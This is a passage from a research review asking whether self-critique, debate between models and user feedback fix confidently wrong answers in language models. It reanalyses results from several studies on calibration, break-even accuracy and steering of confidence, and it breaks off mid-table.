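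With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell slightly. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A self-critique test that allows only short replies could therefore make many errors seem hard to correct when the model just lacked space to work out the answer.

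Some of that gain probably came from the reasoning in the model's long reply rather than from the challenge. Lee read the first answer directly from the probabilities of the four options, so the model did no reasoning before answering. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the model the same number of tokens without challenging it.

Lee also gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. Let a be the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is:

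(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). With Qwen3-4B's rates for long replies, the break-even accuracy is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%.

By this rule, challenging confident answers can help an overconfident model more than a calibrated one, as can raising an abstention cut-off. If a model has these rates at every level of confidence, challenging all its answers at 95% confidence would lower accuracy by about 11 points if 95% of them are right, but raise it by about 9 points if only 60% are. On the across-model reading, challenges would help overconfident models less, but that would be true only if those models were also much worse at correcting errors.

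Lee found that the model was more likely to abandon a right answer under pressure if it had given that answer with low probability. But Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Testing the claim would require splitting the corrections of wrong answers by confidence, which Lee didn't do.

### Errors in a model's own text

Models can miss an error in their own writing that they would catch in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted each error in the user's message in one version and at the start of the model's own reply in the other, where the model continued from it. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

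Tsui defines the blind spot as:

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 50% of the errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/50, or 60%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Models with such training showed little or no blind spot.

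Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word gives no information about where the error is or what the answer should be, so the models must already have been able to make most of these corrections. Tsui thinks their training data explains why they rarely did. In several popular sets of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction. Further training on just 5,306 examples that included such corrections cut one Llama model's blind spot by 76%.

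Tsui also tested steering, using the difference between a model's activations when an error was in its own reply and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting this direction made two small models correct more of their own errors, while a random direction generally had little effect. At the highest steering strength, though, one of the models became much less accurate on the easiest questions.

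These results are encouraging for self-critique, but they may not apply to confident errors, to which a model assigns a high probability. Tsui didn't measure confidence, and the model probably assigned a very low probability to many of the planted errors. For example, a model would rarely write "1 + 1 = 3" on its own.

Models caught far fewer natural errors than the planted errors would suggest. When Tsui moved models' own mistakes into the user's message, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a minimum for how many of their own errors the models could have corrected, since a word like "Wait" might have revealed others. Researchers should test "Wait" on natural errors, sorted by the model's confidence, before anyone relies on it to fix confident errors.

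### Debate between models

Debate might help where self-critique fails, because a second model can criticize the first one's answer without having to find fault with its own. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) tested debate on 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. The task was to decide whether one statement supports the other, attacks it, or does neither.

A version of Gemini 2.5 first gave a probability for each of the three labels. Two debaters then argued for the two most probable labels over two rounds, and a stronger version of Gemini chose the winner. Baba and Chudziak compared debating every pair with debating only the pairs where the first model was unsure.

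Debating every pair had almost no net effect, improving 249 labels and worsening 236. Where the first model's confidence margin was below 0.6, debate improved 54 labels and worsened 41. Where the margin was above 0.8, debate changed 49 labels, and 62% of those changes were for the worse.

These counts are small, and Baba and Chudziak don't report significance tests. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 54 to 41 about one time in five, and the split above 0.8 isn't clearly different from chance either.

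A larger comparison gives stronger evidence. When the system debated only the 332 pairs on which the first model's confidence was 70% or lower, it improved 84 labels and worsened 48. If those were the same debates as in the full run, then debate on the remaining pairs improved 165 labels and worsened 188. So 64% of the changes were improvements when the first model was unsure, compared with 47% when it was confident. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p ≈ 0.001). This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because Baba and Chudziak chose the 70% cut-off after seeing how different cut-offs performed on the same pairs.

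It would be easy to read this as proof that debate can't fix confident errors, but the counts mix two things. Debate can fix a wrong label or spoil a right one, and when the first model is confident, it has more right labels to spoil. Suppose that debate fixes 40% of wrong labels and spoils 8% of right ones, however confident the first model was:

| | First model confident | First model unsure |
|---|---|---|
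| Right and wrong labels before | 90 right, 10 wrong | 50 right, 50 wrong |
| Wrong labels fixed | 4 | 20 |
| Right labels spoiled | About 7 | 4 |
| Share of changes for the worse | 64% | 17% |

Debate would then do more harm than good on the confident labels even though it fixed confident errors as often as other errors. Testing the within-model reading requires the share of wrong labels that debate fixed at each confidence level, which Baba and Chudziak don't give.

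Their solution was to skip debate whenever the first model was confident. With the cut-off at 70%, the system debated only 14% of the pairs and got its best score. The score was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each of the three labels. It was 0.562 without debate, 0.561 with debate on every pair and 0.585 with debate on the uncertain pairs only. (The gain depends heavily on the "attack" label, which applied to only 42 pairs.)

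Skipping the confident pairs avoids the harm, but it also means that no confident error gets fixed. The first model's scores suggest that roughly a third of its labels, or about 800, were wrong. Even if all 332 debated pairs had been mislabeled, more than half of the errors would never have been debated. The average improved because the system stopped trying to correct the errors that the first model was surest of, so the higher score is misleading for someone who cares mainly about confident errors.

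The number of debated pairs is also sensitive to the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 70% to 75% increased the number from 332 to 1,160, presumably because the model gave many labels the same round number as a confidence score. A small change in how a model reports its confidence could therefore determine whether most of its errors are debated.

### Debate in front of human judges

In another form of debate, the models argue and a person decides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 Americans as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They assessed factual claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness."

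Each judge first decided whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, one on each side, and could ask questions before deciding again. In a comparison called consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The effect of debate varied a great deal with how confident the judges were at the start. Rahman and colleagues give their results by confidence as percentages, and the following counts reproduce them:

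| Confidence at the start | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 57% | 77% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 35 of 70 (50.0%) | 18 of 89 (20.2%) | 56% | 67% |
| Strong (70–100) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) | 21 of 160 (13.1%) | 70% | 71% |

In about half of the sessions, the judge began strongly confident, and debate barely improved these judges' accuracy. It corrected 23 of their wrong answers but turned 21 of their right answers wrong. Nearly all of the average gain of 6.9 points came from judges who began less confident. High initial accuracy can't explain this, because 30% of the strongly confident answers were wrong at the start.

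Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy at each confidence level, but didn't test whether correction depends on confidence. None of the differences in correction between the two methods was significant. Consultancy corrected 53.6% of errors at low confidence (p = 0.55 for the difference from debate), 46.5% at moderate confidence (p = 0.67) and 41.9% at strong confidence (p = 0.29). At strong confidence, debate corrected fewer errors than a single adviser who was wrong about half the time, although that difference could easily be chance.

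A test for a trend across the three levels, using the counts in the table, gives p ≈ 0.007 for debate and about 0.3 for consultancy. The p-value for debate is too low, because the test treats all sessions as independent even though only 51 judges took part in the debates, with about nine sessions each. Some judges may be both more confident and more stubborn than others. A multilevel model that groups sessions by judge, instead of by AI model, would be the right way to check.

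The experiment also had no control group of judges who reconsidered their answers without reading any arguments. Hesitant people change their minds more easily, so some of their errors might have disappeared anyway. But if that were the whole explanation, hesitant judges should have abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones. They changed 61.5% of their wrong answers and only 11.8% of their right ones, so the arguments must have moved them towards the truth.

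The strongly confident judges show the same tendency in a weaker form, at 33.3% and 13.1%. The debates shifted them in the right direction, but they had started with so many more right answers than wrong ones that the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Under Lee's break-even rule, an intervention can correct a third of people's confident errors and still leave their accuracy unchanged.

In the debates, people heard a case for each side and had to work out which was right, and they corrected their confident errors less often. The hypercorrection experiments found the opposite, but people in those experiments learned the right answer. Another difference is that people may have political reasons to hold on to a belief about COVID-19 that they wouldn't have for a trivia answer.

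The judge's confidence mattered here, not the models', so the result is more a warning about using people to supervise AI through debate than evidence about overconfident models. Rahman and colleagues also ran the debates with GPT-4o as the judge. It reached 78.5% when they gave it the human judges' background and beliefs and let the debaters see them, but they don't break down those results by how confident the model was at the start.

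## Comparisons between models

Applied across models, the hypothesis is that safety interventions help less when a model is more overconfident to begin with. No published study appears to have tested this by first measuring the calibration of ten or more models and then comparing how much each improved.

Some experiments have included enough models to compare. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models didn't improve, and some got worse. Overconfidence might help explain which models responded badly, but Da Silva and colleagues set out to test whether the methods work beyond the handful of models in the original studies.

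The studies that come closest to testing whether safety interventions work least on the most confidently wrong models cover three to six models. They concern mathematics, exam questions and guessing who wrote a text, so they provide no evidence about harmful behaviour.

### Six models and one extra sentence

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) measured overconfidence and the effect of an intervention in six models. (A different Lee wrote *Room to Reconsider*.) Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The models had to match each answer to its writer and rate their confidence. The answers were misleading because the 17-year-old's was the most formal and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Random matching would get a third right.

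In one version, Lee added a sentence telling the model to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student might for a teacher.

| Model | Confidence before | Accuracy before | Overconfidence gap (points) | Accuracy with the extra sentence | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | −27 | 100% | +6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | +1 | 84% | +21 |
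| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | +10 | 89% | +13 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | +38 | 36% | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | +60 | 22% | −3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | +65 | 18% | −5 |

As the claim predicts, the three models with gaps of 38 points or more gained almost nothing or got slightly worse, while the others improved. The rank correlation between the gap and the change is −0.83. With six models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Only GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

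Regression to the mean and room to improve can't explain the pattern, because both would lead to larger gains in the models that started worst. Lee suggests that the three weakest models were so close to chance that they had little room to move. That could explain why a misleading prompt didn't make them worse, but they had at least 65 points of room to improve.

Ability is a more likely explanation. Confidence ranged only from 64% to 88%, while accuracy ranged from 23% to 94%, so the gap between them mostly reflects how good each model was at the task. A model that can't tell who wrote a text may also be unable to use a hint about it, however confident it is. To separate the effects of ability and confidence, researchers would need models that are equally accurate but differ in confidence.

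GPT-4o's results also count against the idea that very overconfident models ignore changes to the prompt. When Lee introduced the texts as coming from "a written survey", GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 25% to 46% (p = 0.008). This was one of 18 such comparisons, though, so the rise could be luck.

The biggest limitation is that Lee used the same three answers about happiness in all of the more than a thousand sessions. Another three could have produced a different ranking of the models.

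### Ten copies of three small models

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared self-correction and debate in three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) on two sets of questions. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with the numbers replaced by larger, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting.

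Ten copies of a model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. The most common final answer became the team's. In self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In debate, it also saw the other nine copies' answers, reasoning and confidence ratings. In a third condition, meant as a control, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems instead.

The table shows each team's gain, in percentage points, over a single copy answering once.

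| Questions and model | Single copy | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | +35 | +38 | +33 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | +24 | +7 | −4 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | +21 | +21 | +20 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | +9 | +8 | +3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | +12 | +12 | +8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | +2 | −2 | −1 |

(The paper's text describes Ministral's gain from self-correction as the largest in the study. Its own results show that Qwen gained more on GSM-Hard.)

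On GSM-Hard, debate raised accuracy by an average of 16 points across the three models, but debating copies of Ministral did slightly worse than a single copy. On MMLU-Hard, Ministral gained more from debate than the other two models did, so whether a model seems to benefit from debate can depend on the questions.

Llama's stated confidence was the lowest of the three models, and it gained the least from self-correction on both sets, the reverse of what the claim might lead one to expect. This is weak evidence, though, because Llama gained only 2 points less than Ministral on GSM-Hard, and each model answered just 100 questions (three times each), so the difference could easily be chance.

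A less confident model can have just as large an overconfidence gap if it is also less accurate. Before the copies had seen each other's answers, Llama's average confidence was about 89%, compared with 96% to 98% for the other two models, but Llama was also less accurate. The paper doesn't specify which questions these ratings came from. The gaps for all three models were about 70 to 72 points if the ratings came from GSM-Hard, or about 41 to 44 points if they came from MMLU-Hard. In either case, the gaps are too similar to show whether their size affects how well the interventions work.

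The paper gives more detail about confidence after the final round, but those figures are misleading for this purpose because they measure overconfidence too late. On GSM-Hard, the gaps between confidence and accuracy after debate were 42 points for Qwen, 52 for Llama and 84 for Ministral, and the gains were +33, +20 and −4. Models with larger gaps gained less, which fits the claim. But average confidence was between 89% and 98% whether or not debate had helped, so the differences between the gaps mostly reflect how accurate each model was after debate.

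Stated confidence was a poor measure here because 79% to 96% of each model's first-round ratings were exactly 100. Agreement among the ten first answers varied more. For Qwen, 58% of copies gave the most common answer on GSM-Hard, where self-correction added 35 points, compared with 87% on MMLU-Hard, where it added 9. This fits the prediction that resampling and review help most when a model's answers vary, but the two sets of questions also differ in subject, format and difficulty.

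### Why debate failed for one model

On GSM-Hard, Ministral copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other copies' reasoning, compared with 15% on MMLU-Hard. Conformity doesn't seem to explain this, because Ministral's copies adopted the majority's answer only 26.5% of the time on GSM-Hard, much less often than Qwen's or Llama's, and they agreed with each other less after debate than after self-correction.

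Ministral also did 17 points worse with unrelated reasoning in its prompt than with self-correction. Any extra text seems to have disrupted its arithmetic, and this disruption has no obvious connection to its confidence.

The limit on reply length made a large difference on MMLU-Hard. When Bertalanič and Fortuna allowed only 350 tokens per reply, 82% of Ministral's replies in the last round of debate contained no usable answer, usually because they hit the limit. The team scored 40.7%, which was 13 points below the single-copy score of 53.7%. With 1,024 tokens per reply, the team scored 62.0%, about 8 points above the single copy.

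The GSM-Hard experiments kept the 350-token limit, but at most 0.9% of their answers were unusable, so replies cut off by the limit can't explain the 4-point loss. However, the instruction to reason in no more than four lines may have made it harder for Ministral to recover.

The gains also can't be credited to self-correction or debate alone, because the comparison is between one copy answering once and ten copies that each get three attempts and then vote. In a separate test, Bertalanič and Fortuna told a single copy to work carefully and check its answer, and allowed it up to ten times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, Llama scored 40.0% this way and 41.0% with ten copies correcting themselves, so most of its gain could have come from having more room to reason. The same prompt made Ministral worse and raised Qwen to only 43.5%, compared with 61.0% for self-correction.

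### Whether accurate models fix fewer of their errors

A model's accuracy might also affect how it responds to interventions. An accurate model avoids the easy mistakes, so its remaining errors could be unusually hard to correct. In *Feedback Friction*, even the best models still made some errors after repeated, detailed feedback.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports an "accuracy-correction paradox". Three models answered 500 school mathematics problems chosen for their complexity, then reviewed the ones they had got wrong.

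| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Errors it noticed | Errors fixed in one review | Errors fixed in up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 5 (16.7%) | 6 (20%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 43 (29.1%) | 90 (61%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 45 (26.8%) | 114 (68%) |

The most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. After one review, the difference is based on five corrections out of 30, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in six. After three rounds, the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

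Even so, DeepSeek may not be worse at correcting itself, because the models weren't reviewing the same problems. Suppose that GPT-3.5 also missed the 30 problems that DeepSeek missed and, like DeepSeek, fixed five of them in one review. To reach its overall rate of 26.8%, it would have fixed 40 of its other 138 errors, or 29%. The two models would then be equally good at fixing the hard problems, and the paradox would come entirely from GPT-3.5's easier mistakes. Comparing only the problems that all three models got wrong would settle this.

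Li gives a similar explanation, that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But each model classified its own errors, and DeepSeek's percentages (44%, 33% and 22%) can't be shares of 30 errors, though they would fit four, three and two out of nine.

Li reports no confidence ratings. The nearest substitute is whether a model detected its errors when asked if its solution was correct. By that measure, Claude 3 Haiku was the most confidently wrong. It detected only 10% of its errors, but in one review it fixed as large a share of them as GPT-3.5, which detected 82%. This counts against the idea that, across models, interventions work least on the most confidently wrong ones. However, Li doesn't report how often the models rejected their correct answers, and GPT-3.5 may have tended to label solutions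 wrong whether or not they were.

### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Earlier work on more models doesn't show the same paradox. In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether self-correction helps at all, because some studies found gains and others found losses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, helped to explain this by splitting self-correction into two rates:

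- The confidence level is the share of right answers that the model keeps after review.
- The critique score is the share of wrong answers that it makes right.

The name "confidence level" is misleading here because it doesn't measure how sure the model is. A model could keep all its right answers while rating its confidence in each at 60%.

In line with the break-even rule in *Room to Reconsider*, a review can help a weaker model and hurt a stronger one. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B started at 71.0% accuracy, kept 91.7% of its right answers and fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones. It lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions and gained 13, so its accuracy rose to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6%, kept 96.8% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones. It lost about 3 right answers per 100 questions and gained 1.5, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%.

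Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between the two rates. They tried three prompts on Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over three sets of questions. When they simply asked the question again, the model kept 91% of its right answers and fixed 29% of its wrong ones. A prompt that encouraged it to trust its answers changed these figures to 96% and 15%, and one that encouraged it to look for mistakes changed them to 68% and 49%. Neither prompt improved both rates, but training the model on examples of keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones did.

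The same trade-off appears between models. Across the 11 models that Yang and colleagues tested, those that kept more of their right answers tended to fix fewer of their wrong ones. The rank correlation between the two rates was about −0.9 on MMLU (exam questions) and BoolQ (yes/no questions), and −0.3 on GSM8k. Some models seem generally less likely to change an answer, whether right or wrong.

That reluctance could be what makes some models hard to correct, but Yang and colleagues observed it during the review itself, so it can't count as a moderator here. They would have had to measure the models' confidence before the review to find out whether the reluctant models were the overconfident ones. Michael and colleagues measured the calibration of 11 models, but none of them was among the 11 that Yang and colleagues studied.

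More accurate models didn't tend to fix a smaller share of their errors. The rank correlation between starting accuracy and the share of errors fixed was 0.05 on GSM8k and between 0.4 and 0.5 on the other two sets, where more accurate models fixed a somewhat larger share. With 11 models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, and none supports Li's paradox.

Model family seemed to matter more than size. On GSM8k, the two Llama models fixed 45% and 48% of their errors, the two Qwen2.5 models fixed 15% and 8%, and the two open DeepSeek models fixed 6% and 4%, even though one model in each pair was about ten times the size of the other. This supports grouping models by family in any test of whether safety interventions work least on the most confidently wrong models.

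### How headroom favours weaker models

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a clear example of a weaker model's gains looking larger because it has more room to improve. The researchers had a model insert errors, such as swapping a cause and its effect, into answers to 500 difficult user requests. They asked Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B to improve each flawed answer, with and without feedback from a simulated user. They also ran the comparison on 1,000 examples of real user feedback from chatbot conversations.

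The last three columns measure the same improvement in different ways.

| Test and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gain in points | Share of remaining failures removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Planted errors, Qwen | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35 | 61% | 1.6 |
| Real conversations, Gemini | 70% | 89% | 19 | 63% | 1.2 |
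| Real conversations, Qwen | 26% | 53% | 27 | 36% | 1.2 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the smaller model, Qwen, benefits far more from feedback than Gemini does. This is true in percentage points, but Gemini could have gained at most 14 points on the planted errors. Feedback fixed a larger share of Gemini's failures than of Qwen's in both tests. In log-odds, the models gained about equally in the real conversations, and Qwen gained somewhat more on the planted errors.

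The study didn't measure the models' confidence. If Qwen were the more overconfident of the two, the gains in points would be evidence against the claim that interventions work least on the most confidently wrong models, while the shares of failures removed would be evidence for it, even though both measures come from the same results.

Two details make the comparison less certain. Gemini 3 Flash had planted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. In the real conversations, another model judged whether a problem was fixed. Its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

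### Whether overconfidence is a stable trait

A model's overconfidence has to be reasonably stable across sets of questions to be useful for predicting how the model will respond to an intervention. If it changes a lot, measuring it on one set won't reveal much about the model's response on the next.

Some evidence suggests that confidence is fairly stable when the task stays the same. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy questions in pairs. After each of three speeches, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The two chances should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%, but it was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning.

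The average starting confidence ranged from 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for a small version of DeepSeek R1. When the models debated copies of themselves, the same two were the lowest and highest, at 43% and 77%. The ten models ranked similarly in the two set-ups, with a correlation of about 0.65. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek's chat model, which fell from 75% to 55%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed at about 71%.

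Prasad and Nguyen found no link between a model's overconfidence and its size, its benchmark scores or whether it was a reasoning model. They also found that hearing the other side doesn't necessarily make a model less confident. But the models were predicting whether they would win a debate from an assigned side, which is different from being confident about a fact. The experiment also doesn't show whether debate corrects the errors of confident models less often.

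In Lee's study, too, confidence depended more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across the six models, while each model's own ratings typically varied by only 5 to 13 points. For five of the six models, more confident answers were no more likely to be right, and for three of those five they were less likely to be.

The rate of confident errors differs more between models than between languages. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded with strong certainty were wrong, compared with 39% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 49% for an 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o's rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin.

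Stability is much weaker across different kinds of question. The results from Michael and colleagues make it possible to calculate the overconfidence gap of each of their 11 models on six sets. Here are four of the models, with the gaps in percentage points:

| Question set | GPT-o3 | Claude Haiku 3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true or false) | −3 | +12 | +8 | +17 |
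| HaluEval (judging given answers) | +2 | +37 | +44 | +19 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | −15 | +38 | +26 | +55 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 0 | +27 | −4 | +11 |
| SAT-EN (reading) | −22 | −21 | −16 | +2 |
| SciQ (science) | −15 | −10 | −5 | +3 |

GPT-o3 had the lowest gap of all 11 models on five of the six sets, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest on four. Claude Sonnet 4, however, was the most overconfident model on HaluEval and the least overconfident on LifeEval.

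The rankings of the 11 models on any two sets have an average correlation of 0.35. Most of that comes from GPT-o3 and Llama 3.1 8B, and without them the average is close to zero. But the correlation between SAT-EN and SciQ, the two sets on which the models were most accurate, is 0.99. So overconfidence seems to be stable only across some similar tasks. A model's gap on reading questions could be good at predicting its gap on easy science questions without predicting how well it judges a false answer.

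The gap can also change when the answer stays the same. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six recent open models and found that the models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as a user's. Studies that present answers differently may therefore report different levels of overconfidence for the same model.

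*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* offers a reason why the gap varies so much. The researchers weakened models in several ways, including removing some of their memory and cutting their reasoning short, and also tested them with evidence to consult. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence, depending on where their ability came from. Partial or outdated memory made models much more overconfident than knowing nothing relevant or reasoning from evidence did.

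One model could therefore be overconfident about a subject it half remembers and well calibrated about one it has never seen. If so, a gap averaged over many subjects would poorly predict how the model responds to an intervention. It would be better to measure the gap on the kind of question the intervention is meant to improve. The finding also suggests that some overconfident models could respond well to the right intervention, because a model that relies on outdated memories may gain a lot from current documents.

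## Experiments that raise or lower a model's confidence

Confident errors may be hard to fix because of something that accompanies high confidence, such as a falsehood learned in training or a model's weaker ability, rather than because of the confidence itself. The most direct test is to change the model's confidence without changing the error, then see whether the error becomes easier to correct.

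Researchers have tried to raise or lower a model's confidence by editing the confidence ratings in its text, by steering its activations and by training it. All of these experiments use questions with right answers, mostly about mathematics and facts, so they provide no evidence about harmful behaviour.

### Inserting doubt after a wrong step

The most direct test comes from Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. Four open models solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the model rated how sure it was that the step was right and that the whole solution was still on track. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that the right answer was within its reach. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each faulty solution. (Its choice matched Theron's own in 28 of 30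 solutions.)

Theron cut off each solution just after the wrong step, replaced both ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue with no other hint. The study has 27,568 continuations, including those from other versions of the experiment.

| Model | Its own rating at the error | Errors corrected with its own rating | With a 95% tag | With a 10% tag | Difference between tags (points) | Difference in log-odds |
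|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | +6.3 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | +10.2 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | +3.7 | 0.63 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | +22.5 | 2.84 |

The 10% tag led to more corrections than the 95% tag in all four models, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.0022). The tags have the same format, so the effect must come from the number. This is good evidence that a high confidence rating in a model's text makes the model less likely to correct an error. The rating is only part of the obstacle, though, because more than 70% of the errors in every model remained uncorrected with the 10% tag.

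The models already rated their own confidence at 95% or above, so the experiment mostly tests what happens when confidence falls. It also can't compare confident errors with hesitant ones, because the models made hardly any hesitant errors by this measure.

It isn't clear that the tag lowers the model's underlying confidence, since the model may just read "10%" as a hint that something has gone wrong. In another version, Theron left the model's own ratings in place and added a sentence saying that the step contained an error. The 10% tag achieved 40% to 55% of the gain from that sentence. Theron also tried telling the model to re-examine its work whenever its on-track rating fell below 50%, which makes the tag work much like a command. With that instruction, the tag achieved about 90% of the gain in every model except Mistral.

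Reconsidering an error often wasn't enough to fix it. Under those instructions, 92% of Llama's continuations after a 10% tag contained words such as "wait" or "mistake", but only 32.5% reached the right answer. The Google DeepMind study of self-critique found a similar pattern in Gemma, which changed nearly all the wrong answers it detected, but only about a third of the new answers were right.

The results for the four models don't fit the across-model reading well. Phi-4 gave its errors the highest ratings and corrected the fewest unaided, yet it responded most to the 10% tag. Mistral was nearly as confident and corrected the second fewest unaided, and its correction rate rose the least in percentage points. In log-odds, the rate changed least for Qwen, which had the lowest ratings. So neither a model's confidence in its errors nor its unaided correction rate predicted how much it responded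 to the tag.

Ability may explain the contrast between Phi-4 and Mistral. Phi-4 is the largest of the four models and was much better at these problems, so it was probably more likely to find the right answer once it reconsidered. Its result is also less certain. Because it was so good at these problems, few fell in the 15% to 85% range, and Theron could use only 25 of its faulty solutions, compared with 80 for each of the other models. The 95% confidence interval for its 24.5% runs from 12.5% to 38%.

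Low-confidence tags also did harm when the step was correct. With a 10% tag instead of a 95% tag, the share of sound solutions that still ended in the right answer fell from 93% to 89% in Qwen, 82% to 69% in Llama, 70% to 62% in Mistral and 94% to 76% in Phi-4. With the 10% tag, Llama therefore gained about 10 right answers per 100 wrong steps and lost 13 per 100 correct steps. By the break-even reasoning in *Room to Reconsider*, the tag would help Llama only if at least 56% of the steps that received it were wrong. This break-even share was 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. Anyone using this method first needs a fairly reliable way to find the wrong steps.

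### Why the models' own ratings don't do the same job

If a model's ratings fell when it made a mistake, the doubt could come from the model itself. In Theron's experiment, this rarely happened. The on-track rating dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Even Llama's drops were a weak sign of error, because its rating also fell by at least 10 points at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

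Theron also compared on-track ratings from before and after the first error, matched by position in the solution. The rating after the error was lower 56% of the time in Llama and 50% in Phi-4 (chance is 50%, with ties counted as half). All four models respond to a low rating that someone else inserts, but they rarely produce one themselves after making an error.

There are a few possible reasons. After writing a step, a model may tend to continue as if it were right. It may be unable to check the step at all. Or its activations may contain signs of the error that don't affect the number it writes. Theron's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but other studies at least partly support the last one. Simhi and colleagues found that a probe could detect confident slips from a model's activations, and a similar probe works on confident mathematical errors, as described below.

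### Steering confidence in Gemma

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations rather than adding a tag to the text it reads. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering vector from questions the model had answered correctly, subtracting its average activations on the low-confidence ones from those on the high-confidence ones. Using only correct answers meant that the vector wouldn't simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

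On 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when they steered it strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when they steered it strongly towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. Per 100 questions, that means:

| Steering | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
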